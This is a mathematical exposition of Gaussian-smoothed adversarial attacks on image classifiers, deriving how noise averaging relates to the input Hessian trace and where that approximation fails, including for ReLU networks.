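# Gaussian-smoothed adversarial objectives and the Hessian trace

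## Attack objectives, gradients and curvature

An adversarial attack on an image classifier is a search for a small change to a picture, often too small for a person to notice, that makes the classifier give the wrong answer. The attacker usually searches by raising the loss, a number that is high when the classifier does badly. A Gaussian-smoothed attack instead raises the average loss over many copies of the input with random noise added. People who train robust classifiers try to lower the same average. When the noise is small, this average differs from the plain loss by a multiple of the trace of the Hessian matrix, a sum of second derivatives that describes how the loss curves around the input. The trace is therefore the obvious, but not the only, candidate for explaining what smoothing does in practice.

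### The loss and the budget

A classifier takes an input x, which for an image is a list of d pixel values, and computes one score per class. These scores are the logits. They can be any real numbers, and the softmax function turns them into probabilities. With logits z₁, …, z_K for K classes, the probability of class k is

p_k = exp(z_k) / (exp(z₁) + … + exp(z_K)).

The cross-entropy loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the classifier gives to the correct class y, so L(x) = −log p_y(x). For example, if three classes have logits 2, 1 and 0, their probabilities are 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09, and the loss is 0.41 when the first class is correct. If the first two logits are swapped, the classifier picks the second class and the loss rises to 1.41. The attacker wants a wrong label, and the loss is only a proxy for that. When the loss is below log 2 (about 0.69), the label must be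 correct because the correct class has more than half the probability, but with more than two classes the label can still be correct when the loss is above log 2.

Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, introduced the term "adversarial example". They looked for the shortest perturbation that would move an image into a chosen wrong class. Most later work turns the problem round: it fixes how far the attacker may go and asks how high the loss can get. The attacker then solves

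maximise L(x + δ) over δ, subject to ‖δ‖ ≤ ε,

and an adversarial example is a solution x + δ, or a good enough attempt at one, that the classifier gets wrong. (The textbook *Mathematical theory of deep learning* (2024) adds the sensible condition that the classifier got the original right.) The number ε is the perturbation budget, and it means nothing until someone names the norm. Under the ℓ∞ norm, ε limits the change to any single pixel value. Under the ℓ2 norm it limits the Euclidean length of the whole perturbation. A small colour image of 32 × 32 pixels has d = 3,072 values, and a perturbation that shifts every one of them by ε has ℓ∞ size ε but ℓ2 length of about 55ε.

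### One signed step, or many

The attacker chooses δ using the gradient g = ∇L(x), which lists the slope of the loss with respect to each pixel value. To first order, L(x + δ) ≈ L(x) + gᵀδ. Computing g takes one backward pass through the network, but it requires the model's architecture and weights. *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (Wiyatno, Xu and colleagues, 2019) defines an attack with this access as a white-box attack.

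If the linear approximation were exact, the best perturbation under an ℓ∞ budget would be easy to write down: raise a pixel by the full ε where its slope is positive, lower it by ε where the slope is negative. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, turned this into the fast gradient sign method, FGSM:

x_adv = x + ε · sign(∇L(x)).

The predicted increase in loss is ε times the sum of the absolute slopes. Goodfellow and colleagues based their explanation of adversarial examples on this sum. In a linear model with n inputs and weights of average size m, changing each input by ε can change the output by εmn, so many small changes add up to a large one when n is large. On the MNIST handwritten digits, with pixels scaled from 0 to 1, an attack with ε = 0.25 produced error rates of 99.9% in a shallow softmax classifier and 89.4% in a deeper network.

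FGSM buys speed at the price of strength, as *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2016) points out. The loss of a deep network is not linear, and a slope measured at x may be wrong by the time the attacker has travelled the whole budget. Projected gradient descent, PGD, measures the slope again as it goes:

xᵗ⁺¹ = Π( xᵗ + α · sign(∇L(xᵗ)) ).

Here α is a step size, usually well below ε, and Π returns the point to the allowed set. For an ℓ∞ budget, this means clipping each pixel to within ε of its original value. The "descent" is on the negative of the loss, so the attack increases the loss. The attack usually starts from a random point inside the budget.

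PGD is not guaranteed to find the maximum loss. In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) restarted PGD up to 100,000 times around the same image. The runs ended at many different maxima that were far apart but had very similar losses. They conjectured that no attack relying on gradients alone would find much better ones. This is decent evidence but not proof, and they conceded that an isolated higher maximum could exist. The loss that PGD reaches is therefore a lower bound on the true maximum, and a classifier's accuracy under PGD is an upper bound on its accuracy against the best possible attack.

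How much PGD's extra steps matter can depend on how the network was trained. In *Robustness via curvature regularization, and vice versa*, Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues (2018) attacked a standard network on CIFAR-10, a set of 32 × 32 colour photographs in ten classes, with an ℓ∞ budget of 4 on the 0–255 pixel scale. The network's accuracy was 38.0% under FGSM and 0.5% under seven steps of PGD. After they trained it further on adversarial examples, its accuracy was 61.0% under FGSM and 57.2% under PGD, so a single step did nearly as well as seven. In their explanation, the extra training reduced the curvature of the loss, making it much closer to linear around each image, so the first gradient was still a good guide at the edge of the budget.

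### Curvature and the trace

The input Hessian H collects the second derivatives of the loss with respect to the input, H_ij = ∂²L/∂x_i∂x_j. (Much of machine learning uses "Hessian" for second derivatives in the weights, which is a different matrix.) It supplies the next term of the approximation:

L(x + δ) ≈ L(x) + gᵀδ + ½ δᵀHδ.

H is symmetric, so it has d perpendicular eigenvectors. A step of length t along an eigenvector with eigenvalue λ changes the loss by ½λt² in addition to the gradient term. The loss curves upwards along eigenvectors with positive eigenvalues and downwards along those with negative ones. The trace of H is the sum of its diagonal entries, which equals the sum of its eigenvalues. It is also called the Laplacian of the loss.

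A sum can hide a great deal. Consider an input with only two coordinates and the loss

L(x₁, x₂) = 1 + 2.5x₁² − 2.5x₂².

At the origin the loss is 1, the eigenvalues are 5 and −5, and the trace is 0, but the surface is curved. A step of 0.2 along the first axis raises the loss to 1.1, and the same step along the second lowers it to 0.9. The average loss around the circle of radius 0.2 is still exactly 1. If the second eigenvalue is 5 instead of −5, the trace is 10 and the loss is 1.1 everywhere on the circle. The trace reflects this change in the average loss, but an attacker with an ℓ2 budget of 0.2 can reach the same maximum of 1.1 on either surface.

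Robustness researchers therefore tend to study the largest eigenvalue. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues derived bounds on the shortest perturbation that fools a two-class classifier, assuming that the quadratic approximation holds. Suppose the gradient has length 1 and the loss must rise by 1 to change the label. If the largest eigenvalue is 0, the perturbation must have length at least 1. If the largest eigenvalue is 5, their lower bound drops to 0.46. The formula does not include the trace. *Low Curvature Activations Reduce Overfitting in Adversarial Training* (2021) likewise ties robustness to a low maximum eigenvalue. For real images, the trace need not rise and fall with the largest eigenvalue. On CIFAR-10, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues found that only a few of the 3,072 eigenvalues were large, and the trace also includes thousands of small ones of either sign.

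### The smoothed loss

Smoothing replaces L(x) by its mean over a random perturbation ξ:

smoothed loss at x = E[L(x + ξ)].

Smoothing with random noise is older than adversarial examples. *Randomized Smoothing for Stochastic Optimization* (2011) uses it to make nondifferentiable convex functions differentiable, and allows the noise to be Gaussian or uniform on a ball or a cube. All three distributions appear in work on attacks and defences. For Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ per coordinate, L_σ(x) usually denotes the smoothed loss.

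| Noise | Distribution of ξ | Variance per coordinate | Typical length when d = 3,072 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian | N(0, σ²I) | σ² | 55σ |
| Uniform ball | every point with ‖ξ‖₂ ≤ r equally likely | r²/(d + 2) | just under r |
| Uniform cube | each coordinate uniform on [−a, a] | a²/3 | 32a |

In thousands of dimensions, a noisy copy almost never lands close to x. Gaussian samples lie in a thin shell at a distance of about σ√d from x, and samples from a ball lie mostly near its surface. For sufficiently small noise, only the variance per coordinate matters, so a Gaussian of standard deviation σ corresponds to a cube of half-width σ√3 or a ball of radius σ√(d + 2).

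The mean is an integral over every pixel value at once, so nobody can compute it exactly for a real network. In *Attacking Adversarial Defences by Smoothing the Loss Landscape*, Eustratiadis, Gouk and colleagues (2022) estimate it in the usual way, by averaging the losses of m noisy copies. The gradient matters more for an attack, and they estimate it the same way, averaging the gradients at the m noisy copies and using the result where PGD would use ∇L(xᵗ).

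That substitution gives the attack of Wu, Zhu and colleagues (2018), in *Understanding and Enhancing the Transferability of Adversarial Examples*. The attacker keeps the model's weights fixed and solves

maximise E[L(x + δ + ξ)] over δ, subject to ‖δ‖ ≤ ε.

The budget limits δ but not the noise ξ, which is used only to compute the attack and isn't part of the finished adversarial example. The attacker can therefore make the noise as large as they like. Wu and colleagues mostly set σ to 15 on the 0–255 scale, with budgets of 10 or 15.

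Someone training a classifier can instead minimise the same average, E[L(x + ξ; θ)], over the training data by adjusting the weights θ. Smoothing adds a positive multiple of the trace to the loss, so an attacker who maximises the sum favours points where the trace is high. The attacker therefore prefers a flat maximum to a sharp peak of the same height, where the surface falls away on all sides and the trace is strongly negative. A trainer who minimises the sum favours weights that make the trace low, and a negative trace lowers the average more than a trace close to zero.

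### Average and worst case

Any one input now has three losses: the loss at the point itself, the average loss over noise, and the worst-case loss, which is the highest within the budget. *Probabilistically Robust Learning* (Robey, Chamon and colleagues, 2022) sets out the three corresponding training problems. The gaps between these losses can be very large. For example, if the loss is 0.1 at the point and over 99.9% of the surrounding cube, and 10 in the remaining 0.1%, the average is 0.11 and the worst case is 10.

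Real networks behave rather like this. Szegedy and colleagues found adversarial perturbations for a small MNIST network with two hidden layers of 200 units. The perturbations changed pixels by 0.065 on average (root mean square, on a scale from 0 to 1), and the network misclassified every perturbed image. With Gaussian noise of standard deviation 0.1, which is appreciably larger, it misclassified none of the images, and with noise of standard deviation 0.3 it misclassified 4.3%.

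The linear term accounts for much of this. Noise that is symmetric around zero has, on average, no component along any fixed direction, including the gradient. Goodfellow and colleagues make this point against using noise as a defence. If a perturbation changes each of 3,072 pixel values by ε with random signs, and all the slopes are of equal size, the typical change in a linear loss is about 55 times smaller than the change FGSM gets by choosing the signs. Averaging over the random signs removes the linear term, which FGSM relies on, and leaves curvature as the lowest-order effect.

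The worst-case loss over a set of perturbations is never below the average loss over the same set. Goodfellow and colleagues could therefore describe training on worst-case examples as minimising an upper bound on the expected loss under uniform noise of half-width ε. With Gaussian noise, the average loss L_σ(x) can exceed the highest loss the attacker can reach, because some of the noise always falls outside the attacker's budget. Robey and colleagues propose an intermediate measure, the lowest level that the loss exceeds on at most a fraction ρ of perturbations. For the imaginary input above, that level is 0.1 when ρ is 1%, so the measure does not reflect the dangerous region.

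An attacker who wants the worst case but maximises the average is deliberately optimising a different objective, and so is a trainer who wants protection against the worst case but minimises the average. Averaging may still help through the Hessian trace, by steering the attacker towards flatter maxima or the trainer towards weights with less upward curvature. It may also help where the gradient at a single point is erratic, because the mean of many nearby gradients is a steadier guide, whatever the trace is. An attack that improves with smoothing is compatible with both explanations.

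## How averaging over noise produces the Hessian trace

To see how the Gaussian-smoothed loss L_σ(x) = E[L(x + ξ)] differs from L(x), expand the loss around x:

L(x + ξ) = L(x) + gᵀξ + ½ ξᵀHξ + terms of third order and higher.

Then average term by term. L(x) is a constant. The linear term averages to gᵀE[ξ], which is zero because the noise has mean zero. The quadratic term is a double sum, ½ Σ_i Σ_j H_ij ξ_i ξ_j. Two different coordinates of the noise are independent, so E[ξ_i ξ_j] = 0 when i ≠ j, while E[ξ_i²] = σ². Only the diagonal entries of H survive:

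E[ξᵀHξ] = σ² (H₁₁ + … + H_dd) = σ² tr H.

For small noise, therefore,

L_σ(x) ≈ L(x) + (σ²/2) tr H(x).

Jacobsen, Gegenfurtner and Arvanitidis (2025), in *Staying on the Manifold*, follow the same steps and then remove the component of the noise perpendicular to the surface on which the data are assumed to lie. For noise with a general covariance matrix C, the second-order term is ½ tr(CH). The plain trace appears only because ordinary Gaussian noise has the same variance in every direction.

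The third-order term vanishes because ξ and −ξ are equally likely, and so does every other odd term. For the fourth-order term we need E[ξ_i⁴] = 3σ⁴ and E[ξ_i² ξ_j²] = σ⁴. Putting these into the Taylor series, with its factor of 1/24, gives (σ⁴/8) Δ²L, where ΔL = tr H and Δ²L is the Laplacian of the Laplacian. Hence

L_σ = L + (σ²/2) tr H + (σ⁴/8) Δ²L + …

*Learning with Locally Private Examples by Inverse Weierstrass Private Stochastic Gradient Descent* (Dufraiche, Mangold and colleagues, 2026) gives the whole series, whose k-th term is σ²ᵏ/(2ᵏ k!) times the Laplacian applied k times.

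Papers differ on the size of the error after the trace term. *PRISM* (Xu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) adds Gaussian noise to some of a language model's input vectors and gives the error as O(σ³). This is correct, but if the loss has bounded fourth derivatives, the cubic term averages to zero and the error is O(σ⁴).

### Balls, spheres and cubes

The second-order argument uses only the assumptions that the noise has zero mean and that its coordinates are uncorrelated with equal variances. For any such noise, Gaussian or not, the coefficient of the trace is half the variance per coordinate.

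| Noise | Coefficient of tr H | Coefficient of Δ²L |
|---|---|---|
| Gaussian, standard deviation σ | σ²/2 | σ⁴/8 |
| Uniform in a ball of radius r | r²/(2(d + 2)) | r⁴/(8(d + 2)(d + 4)) |
| Uniform on a sphere of radius r | r²/(2d) | r⁴/(8d(d + 2)) |
| Uniform in a cube of half-width a | a²/6 | no single coefficient |

The rows for the ball and the sphere come from a formula that Pizzetti published in 1909. Charro, Lebiedzik and Raihen (2026), in *On the characterization of polyharmonic functions through iterated means*, state it for any dimension and any number of terms. The sphere's coefficient is also known from machine learning research on flat minima. *How Does Sharpness-Aware Minimization Minimize Sharpness?* (2022) derives it for random perturbations of fixed length in a network's weights, with the Hessian taken with respect to those weights.

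If we match the variances, the ball and the sphere are also nearly the same as the Gaussian at fourth order. In 3,072 dimensions, their fourth-order coefficients are smaller than the Gaussian's by less than 0.1%. The cube's fourth-order term, however, is the matching Gaussian term minus (a⁴/180) Σ_i ∂⁴L/∂x_i⁴, which depends on how the loss varies along individual pixels. Rotating the pixel axes would change this term but not the ones for the Gaussian, ball or sphere.

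### Smoothing as the spread of heat

Eustratiadis and colleagues call their smoothing the Weierstrass transform, an old name for convolution with a Gaussian. If L(x) is the initial temperature at x and heat spreads according to the heat equation, ∂u/∂t = Δu, then the temperature after time t is L smoothed with a Gaussian of variance 2t. The smoothed loss L_σ is therefore the temperature at time σ²/2.

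(The convention varies. The classical transform stops at t = 1, which gives the kernel e^(−x²/4)/√(4π). Its variance is 2, and Eustratiadis and colleagues print √2, which is its standard deviation. *Hermite rank, power rank and the generalized Weierstrass transform* (2016) uses a kernel of variance 1 and mentions the other in a footnote.)

To check the claim, write s for the variance and φ_s(u) for the Gaussian density. Differentiating φ_s once with respect to s, or twice with respect to u and halving, gives the same result:

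∂φ_s/∂s = ½ Δφ_s = (‖u‖²/(2s²) − d/(2s)) φ_s.

The smoothed loss is a weighted average of fixed loss values with φ_s as the weight, so it obeys the same equation. As the variance increases, the smoothed loss changes at a rate of half its own Hessian trace. Adding up these changes from s = 0 to s = σ² gives

L_σ(x) = L(x) + ½ ∫ T(s) ds,

where T(s) is the Hessian trace at x of the loss already smoothed with variance s. This formula is exact for any σ, provided the loss is continuous and doesn't grow too fast. The approximation L + (σ²/2) tr H replaces T(s) with its starting value T(0) all the way along. So the approximation is good as long as the smoothing itself has not yet changed the trace much.

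Heat also helps explain intuitively why the attacker prefers flat maxima. A small hot spot cools faster than a wide one that starts at the same temperature. Smoothing, like the spread of heat, can happen in stages. Smoothing with σ = 3 and then with σ = 4 is the same as smoothing once with σ = 5, because the variances add.

### The gradient needs a third derivative

A gradient attack uses the slope of the smoothed loss rather than its value. Moving x moves every noisy copy by the same amount, so the gradient of the average is the average of the gradients:

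∇L_σ(x) = E[∇L(x + ξ)].

Each component of ∇L is itself a function of x, and the expansion applies to it as it did to L. The result is

∇L_σ = ∇L + (σ²/2) ∇(tr H) + …

The correction is the gradient of the trace, which consists of third derivatives of the loss. Even a large trace doesn't affect the attack if it is constant nearby. For example, the loss 1 + 2.5x₁² + 2.5x₂² has a Hessian trace of 10, and smoothing raises the loss by 5σ² at every point without changing its gradient. Smoothing any exact quadratic likewise adds a constant and leaves the gradient unchanged. An attacker who averages m noisy gradients on a quadratic gets g plus H times the mean of the m noise vectors, so the extra computation only adds sampling error to the original gradient g.

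The cubic L(x) = x³ is the simplest loss on which smoothing changes the direction of attack. Its slope at 0 is zero, so a plain gradient attack starting there does not move. The smoothed loss is E[(x + ξ)³] = x³ + 3σ²x, which has slope 3σ² at 0, so the smoothed attack moves to the right, where both the loss and the Hessian trace, 6x, increase.

The correction has even less effect in an ℓ∞ attack such as PGD, because each step uses only the signs of the slopes. Small noise changes the step for a given pixel only if the correction has the opposite sign to the slope and is larger in magnitude. This will mostly happen at pixels where the slope was already close to zero.

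During training, however, changing the weights can alter the trace even if the loss is exactly quadratic in the input. Smoothing can therefore strongly affect training through the trace while leaving an attack on the same loss unchanged.

### Stein's identity

An attacker can also compute the smoothed gradient without any gradients of L. Write the average as an integral over the noisy point z = x + ξ:

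L_σ(x) = ∫ L(z) φ(z − x) dz,

where φ is the Gaussian density with variance σ². On the right, x now appears only in the density, so that is all we have to differentiate. The gradient of φ(z − x) with respect to x is φ(z − x)(z − x)/σ². Putting this in and writing ξ for z − x again gives

∇L_σ(x) = E[ξ L(x + ξ)] / σ².

We already know that the left side equals E[∇L(x + ξ)]. Equating the two expressions gives Stein's identity, after the statistician Charles Stein:

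E[ξ L(x + ξ)] = σ² E[∇L(x + ξ)].

The expression in loss values gives more weight to noise vectors that lead to a higher loss, so it points uphill. For the cubic at 0 it gives E[ξ · ξ³]/σ² = 3σ⁴/σ² = 3σ², as before.

Applying the same argument to each component of the gradient produces the Hessian of the smoothed loss, and its trace:

H_σ(x) = E[ξ ∇L(x + ξ)ᵀ] / σ² and tr H_σ(x) = E[ξᵀ∇L(x + ξ)] / σ².

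These are averages of the curvature over the noise, and they can differ a great deal from the curvature at x.

The proof never differentiates L. As *Sensivity of the Hermite rank* (2017) observes of the same integral, the smoothed function is smooth even when the original is not. The formula in loss values therefore works even if the loss has kinks or jumps, whereas averaging gradients works with kinks but fails with jumps. Suppose the loss is 0 to the left of the origin and 1 to the right. Its slope is zero everywhere except at the jump, so an average of sampled slopes is zero. But the smoothed loss rises from 0 to 1, and the formula in loss values correctly gives its slope at the origin as 1/(σ√(2π)), or about 4 when σ = 0.1.

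In practice, these averages come from a finite number of samples, and the trace term is hard to measure when the noise is small. The linear term gᵀξ averages to zero only in the limit of infinitely many samples. In a single sample, its typical size is σ‖g‖, while the trace term is (σ²/2) tr H. With ‖g‖ = 1 and tr H = 10, it takes 16 samples at σ = 0.05 to reduce the sampling error to the size of the trace term, and 1,600 at σ = 0.005. Averaging the loss at x + ξ and x − ξ cancels the linear terms exactly.

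### Where the truncated formula fails

Waves show most clearly how far the trace term can be trusted. Each application of the Laplacian to cos(kx) multiplies it by −k², so the series adds up to

E[cos(k(x + ξ))] = exp(−k²σ²/2) · cos(kx).

Smoothing leaves the wave where it is and shrinks it. *Poisson summation formulas* (2025) states the general version: a Gaussian multiplies every frequency in a function by a factor of this form. In d dimensions k is the length of the wave's frequency vector. The truncated series replaces the exponential with its first few terms:

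| kσ | Exact factor | Up to the trace term | Up to the σ⁴ term |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.882 | 0.875 | 0.883 |
| 1 | 0.607 | 0.5 | 0.625 |
| 2 | 0.135 | −1 | 1 |
| 4 | 0.0003 | −7 | 25 |

At kσ = 0.5, the trace formula is off by less than 1%. At kσ = 2, smoothing almost removes the wave, but the formula gives an inverted wave of full height. Adding the next term in the expansion gives the original, unsmoothed wave. At kσ = 4, the extra term makes the error much larger.

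The full series nevertheless converges to the right answer in every row. Dufraiche and colleagues give sufficient conditions for this. For some constant a, the function must grow no faster than a multiple of exp(a‖x‖²), and its k-th repeated Laplacian at x must be at most a multiple of (4a)ᵏ k!. The k-th term of the series is then at most a multiple of (2aσ²)ᵏ, so the series converges if σ² < 1/(2a). Sines, cosines, polynomials and exponentials meet these conditions. However, convergence of the full series does not guarantee that its first two terms give a good approximation.

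The truncated formula can also underestimate the smoothed loss. For a linear two-class model with weights θ and the exponential loss exp(−yθᵀx), where y is 1 or −1, Dufraiche and colleagues find that smoothing multiplies the loss by exp(σ²‖θ‖²/2). When σ‖θ‖ = 2, this factor is 7.4, but the truncated formula gives 3.

(The shape of the noise also matters for waves. A Gaussian never turns a wave upside down, but averaging over a sphere can. In three dimensions the factor is sin(kr)/(kr), as *Measure Concentration on Fermi Balls* (2014) records, and this is negative when kr lies between π and 2π. In thousands of dimensions the sphere's factor is close to the Gaussian's. A cube has the factor sin(ka)/(ka) for a wave that runs along a single pixel axis, however many other pixels there are.)

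An attacker may have good reason to use noise far beyond the range of the trace formula. Consider a loss with one input, a broad hill and a fine ripple:

L(x) = sin x + 0.3 sin 20x.

The slope is cos x + 6 cos 20x. The ripple contributes less than a third as much as the hill to the height of the loss, but six times as much to its slope. Near x = 0 the hill rises to the right, but the total slope is negative at about 45% of points. At x = π/20, for instance, it is −5.0. An attacker who follows the plain gradient in small steps soon reaches the top of a ripple and stops, even though the hill is still rising.

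Smoothing with σ = 0.2 gives kσ = 0.2 for the hill, whose slope keeps exp(−0.02), or 98%, of its size. For the ripple, kσ = 4, and the slope falls from 6 to 6 · exp(−8), about 0.002. At x = π/20 the smoothed slope is +0.97, so the attacker can climb to the top of the hill near π/2. The trace formula can't explain this, because at x = 0 the second-order formula gives a slope of −41, while the actual smoothed slope is 0.98.

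Smoothing is therefore most useful here just where the trace formula is wrong. It helps the attacker by removing high frequencies, and the ripple it removes dominates the trace at the starting point. The attacker does have to choose σ sensibly, because at σ = 2 the hill has also lost 86% of its slope. The smoothed loss has its maximum very close to π/2, where the true loss is 1.0, slightly below the nearest ripple tops at about 1.3. A few final gradient steps on the unsmoothed loss would recover most of the difference.

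The trace formula also assumes that the second derivatives exist and are continuous near x. Charro and colleagues discuss a function in the plane, due to Cheng, that equals x² + y² above the horizontal axis and x² − y² below it. The two halves join without a kink, but the trace jumps from 4 to 0 across the axis. At a point on the axis, the average over a disc of radius r exceeds the value at the centre by r²/4, which is midway between the r²/2 given by the upper trace and the 0 given by the lower one. A network with kinks doesn't even have first derivatives at some inputs.

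### Why the number of pixels matters

Noise that is small in each pixel can still have a large overall length, about σ√d. If the average of the Hessian's d eigenvalues is λ, the trace term equals ½(σ√d)²λ. This is the change in loss due to curvature over a step of length σ√d in a direction of average curvature.

The truncated trace formula can be badly wrong when the number of inputs, d, is large. For a single round peak, exp(−‖x‖²/(2w²)), smoothing multiplies the height by (1 + σ²/w²)^(−d/2), whereas the formula gives 1 − dσ²/(2w²). If σ is a tenth of the width w, both expressions give 0.995 with one input, and they give 0.951 and 0.950 with ten. With 3,072 inputs, the true factor is about 0.0000002 and the formula gives −14.4. The noise on each input is the same in all three cases, but with 3,072 inputs a typical noisy copy lies more than five widths away from the peak.

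The error bound depends on the same length, σ√d. Suppose the fourth derivative of the loss along any direction never exceeds M in magnitude. Then the trace formula's error is at most Mσ⁴d(d + 2)/24, which for large d is close to M(σ√d)⁴/24. So in general the first few terms of the Taylor series need to describe the loss well over steps of length σ√d, not just σ.

Networks with few large eigenvalues, like those of Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues, may cause less trouble than the round peak. If the peak is curved in only ten of the 3,072 directions and flat in the others, the figures are again 0.951 and 0.950. But many small eigenvalues can outweigh a few large ones in the trace. With ten eigenvalues of 5 and the remaining 3,062 at −0.02, the trace is −11. Smoothing would then lower the loss slightly, even though the surface curves steeply upwards in ten directions and is nearly flat in the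 rest.

The number of pixels matters less for estimating the average. If the loss never changes faster than K per unit of distance, the Gaussian Poincaré inequality limits the typical sampling error with m noisy copies to Kσ/√m, which does not depend on the dimension d. A larger image therefore needs more samples only if its loss is steeper. Eustratiadis and colleagues prove a more pessimistic bound. Its main term grows like σ√(d/m), which suggests that larger images need more samples even when the loss is no steeper.

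Wu and colleagues mostly chose a noise level σ at least as large as their ℓ∞ budget ε. That budget limits the perturbation's length to ε√d, so their noisy copies typically lie at least as far from the current point as the whole attack can move. In the standard network of Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues, a single gradient was already a poor guide over a smaller budget. A quadratic approximation should hold farther out than a linear one, but it would be surprising if it held over the distances in Wu and colleagues' attack.

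Direct measurements of the higher-order terms are scarce. In *Explicit Regularisation in Gaussian Noise Injections*, Camuto, Willetts and colleagues (2020) compared a second-order term with the remainder, using six-layer networks with 256 units per layer and noise variances from 0.1 to 4. The second-order term was larger for every batch they tried, over 250 random initialisations, and stayed larger through the first 100 training steps. This is only mildly encouraging for the truncated formula. They added noise to the hidden layers as well as the input, and their second-order term contains only one of the two parts of the Hessian. Most importantly, a network at or near its random starting weights has had little chance to learn the fine detail that makes the higher-order terms large.

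## What happens in ReLU networks, where the Hessian is mostly zero

Many image classifiers build their hidden layers from rectified linear units, or ReLUs. A ReLU neuron takes a weighted sum a of its inputs and outputs max(0, a). If the other operations in the network are linear, every logit is a piecewise linear function of the image. The space of images then divides into a finite number of regions, and inside each region the logit is linear and its Hessian is zero. Small noise still changes the average logit, because it moves some copies of the input across the boundaries between regions (the kinks), where the slope jumps. The trace formula leaves out this effect and gives a change of zero at almost every input, because the Hessian there is zero.

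### A single kink

Take a ReLU with one input, and let t be the signed distance from the kink. The smoothed ReLU is the average of max(0, t + ξ), to which only noise with ξ > −t contributes. Integrating t and ξ separately over that range gives

E[max(0, t + ξ)] = tΦ(t/σ) + σφ(t/σ),

where Φ and φ are now the cumulative distribution and density of the standard normal. Alfadly, Bibi and Ghanem (2019), in *Analytical Moment Regularizer for Gaussian Robust Networks*, use the same formula to compute a network's average output under noise. Its slope is Φ(t/σ) and its second derivative is φ(t/σ)/σ.

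| Position t | Rise due to smoothing | Slope before | Slope after | Second derivative after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −2σ | 0.008σ | 0 | 0.02 | 0.05/σ |
| −σ | 0.083σ | 0 | 0.16 | 0.24/σ |
| 0 | 0.399σ | undefined | 0.50 | 0.40/σ |
| σ | 0.083σ | 1 | 0.84 | 0.24/σ |
| 2σ | 0.008σ | 1 | 0.98 | 0.05/σ |

At the kink, smoothing raises the function by σ/√(2π), or about 0.40σ, whereas the change in the trace formula is proportional to σ². With σ = 0.01, the rise is about 0.004, which is about 80 times the rise for a smooth function with a second derivative of 1.

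The exact heat formula from the previous section still works. At the kink, the second derivative after smoothing with variance s is T(s) = 1/√(2πs). This diverges as s → 0, but half its integral from 0 to σ² is finite and equals σ/√(2π). The truncated formula fails because it uses T(0), which doesn't exist at the kink and is zero everywhere else.

Smoothing has an even larger effect on the gradient. At the kink, the smoothed slope is one half, however small σ is. Just below the kink, the neuron is off and contributes nothing to the plain gradient, but it still contributes to the smoothed gradient. An attacker can therefore tell that a small step would switch the neuron on.

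The area under the second-derivative curve is 1 for every σ, which equals the jump in slope at the kink. Smoothing therefore spreads the kink's curvature over a band a few σ wide without changing the total.

### Many neurons, many kinks

With d inputs, a neuron in the first hidden layer has its kink along a flat surface. Only the component of the noise perpendicular to that surface affects the neuron, so the one-dimensional calculation carries over, multiplied by the length of the neuron's weight vector. If a network has one hidden layer and neuron i has weight vector w_i, outgoing weight v_i and distance t_i from its kink, the Hessian trace of the smoothed output is

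tr H_σ = Σ_i v_i ‖w_i‖ φ(t_i/σ)/σ.

A neuron with a negative outgoing weight contributes negative curvature. *Low Curvature Activations Reduce Overfitting in Adversarial Training* gives the Hessian for smooth activation functions, and there too the outgoing weights set the sign of each neuron's contribution. For activations with a kink, the paper uses the difference between the two slopes as an approximate curvature. This difference equals the area under the second derivative's spike at the kink, which smoothing spreads out.

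Deeper networks have no such simple formula, because the noise is no longer Gaussian after the first ReLU layer. Alfadly and colleagues avoid this problem by treating everything after that layer as linear.

The change grows like σ or σ² depending on how close together the kinks are. Suppose kinks with a slope change of c lie at regular intervals h along a line. If σ is much smaller than h, smoothing does almost nothing at most inputs and has an effect of order σ at the few near a kink. If σ is much larger than h, smoothing blurs the kinks into a nearly constant curvature of c/h, and the σ² rule applies again. Averaged over all positions, the change is (σ²/2)(c/h) in both cases. A large network can therefore behave under noise as if it had an ordinary Hessian trace, even though the Hessian of its logits is zero almost everywhere.

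### The curvature that the loss adds

The cross-entropy loss is a curved function of the logits, so its input Hessian needn't be zero. Away from kinks it is

H = Jᵀ(diag p − ppᵀ)J,

where J is the Jacobian of the logits (one row per class, holding that logit's gradient), p is the vector of class probabilities and diag p is the matrix with p on its diagonal. Singla, Wallace and colleagues (2019), in *Understanding Impacts of High-Order Loss Approximations and Features in Deep Learning Interpretation*, derive this formula and prove that H has no negative eigenvalues. Yao, Gholami and colleagues (2018), in *Hessian-based Analysis of Large Batch Training and Robustness to Adversaries*, had already proved the same about the sign.

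To see why, move the input in a direction v. The logits then change at rates u = Jv, and the second derivative of the loss in that direction is

vᵀHv = Σ_k p_k u_k² − (Σ_k p_k u_k)².

This is the variance of the rates when class k has probability p_k, and a variance is never negative. The correct label doesn't appear in the formula, so the Hessian is the same whether the classifier is right or wrong.

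According to *Why Adversarial Training of ReLU Networks Is Difficult?* (2022), the eigenvalues of the middle matrix are at most the largest value of 2p_k(1 − p_k). This bound is 0.5 when some class has probability 0.5, and about 0.02 when the top class has probability 0.99. A confident classifier therefore has little curvature for most inputs unless its logits are very steep. CIFAR-10 has ten classes, so at most nine of the Hessian's 3,072 eigenvalues at an image can be non-zero. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues reported small eigenvalues of both signs on CIFAR-10. If their networks were piecewise linear, the negative ones must have come from kinks or measurement error.

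When the classifier is confident and there are many classes, even the direction of the Hessian's main eigenvector adds little to the gradient. Singla and colleagues prove that the Hessian then has approximately one non-zero eigenvalue, whose eigenvector is nearly parallel to the gradient. They tested this on 1,000 ImageNet photographs by computing which pixels mattered most to a ResNet-50, with and without the Hessian. The results were similar for confident predictions but differed noticeably for uncertain ones.

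The trace formula fails near a concave kink, where small noise can lower the loss. This Hessian has no negative eigenvalues, so its trace is never negative and the formula never predicts a decrease. Consider a two-class network with one input, in which the correct logit exceeds the other by |x|. Two ReLU neurons can compute this difference, since |x| = max(0, x) + max(0, −x). The loss is log(1 + exp(−|x|)), which has a sharp peak of 0.693 at x = 0. With σ = 0.1, smoothing lowers the loss at the peak by 0.039, and the second derivative of the smoothed loss there is −3.7. The trace formula instead predicts a rise of about 0.001, because the second derivative of the original loss is about +0.25 just to either side of the peak.

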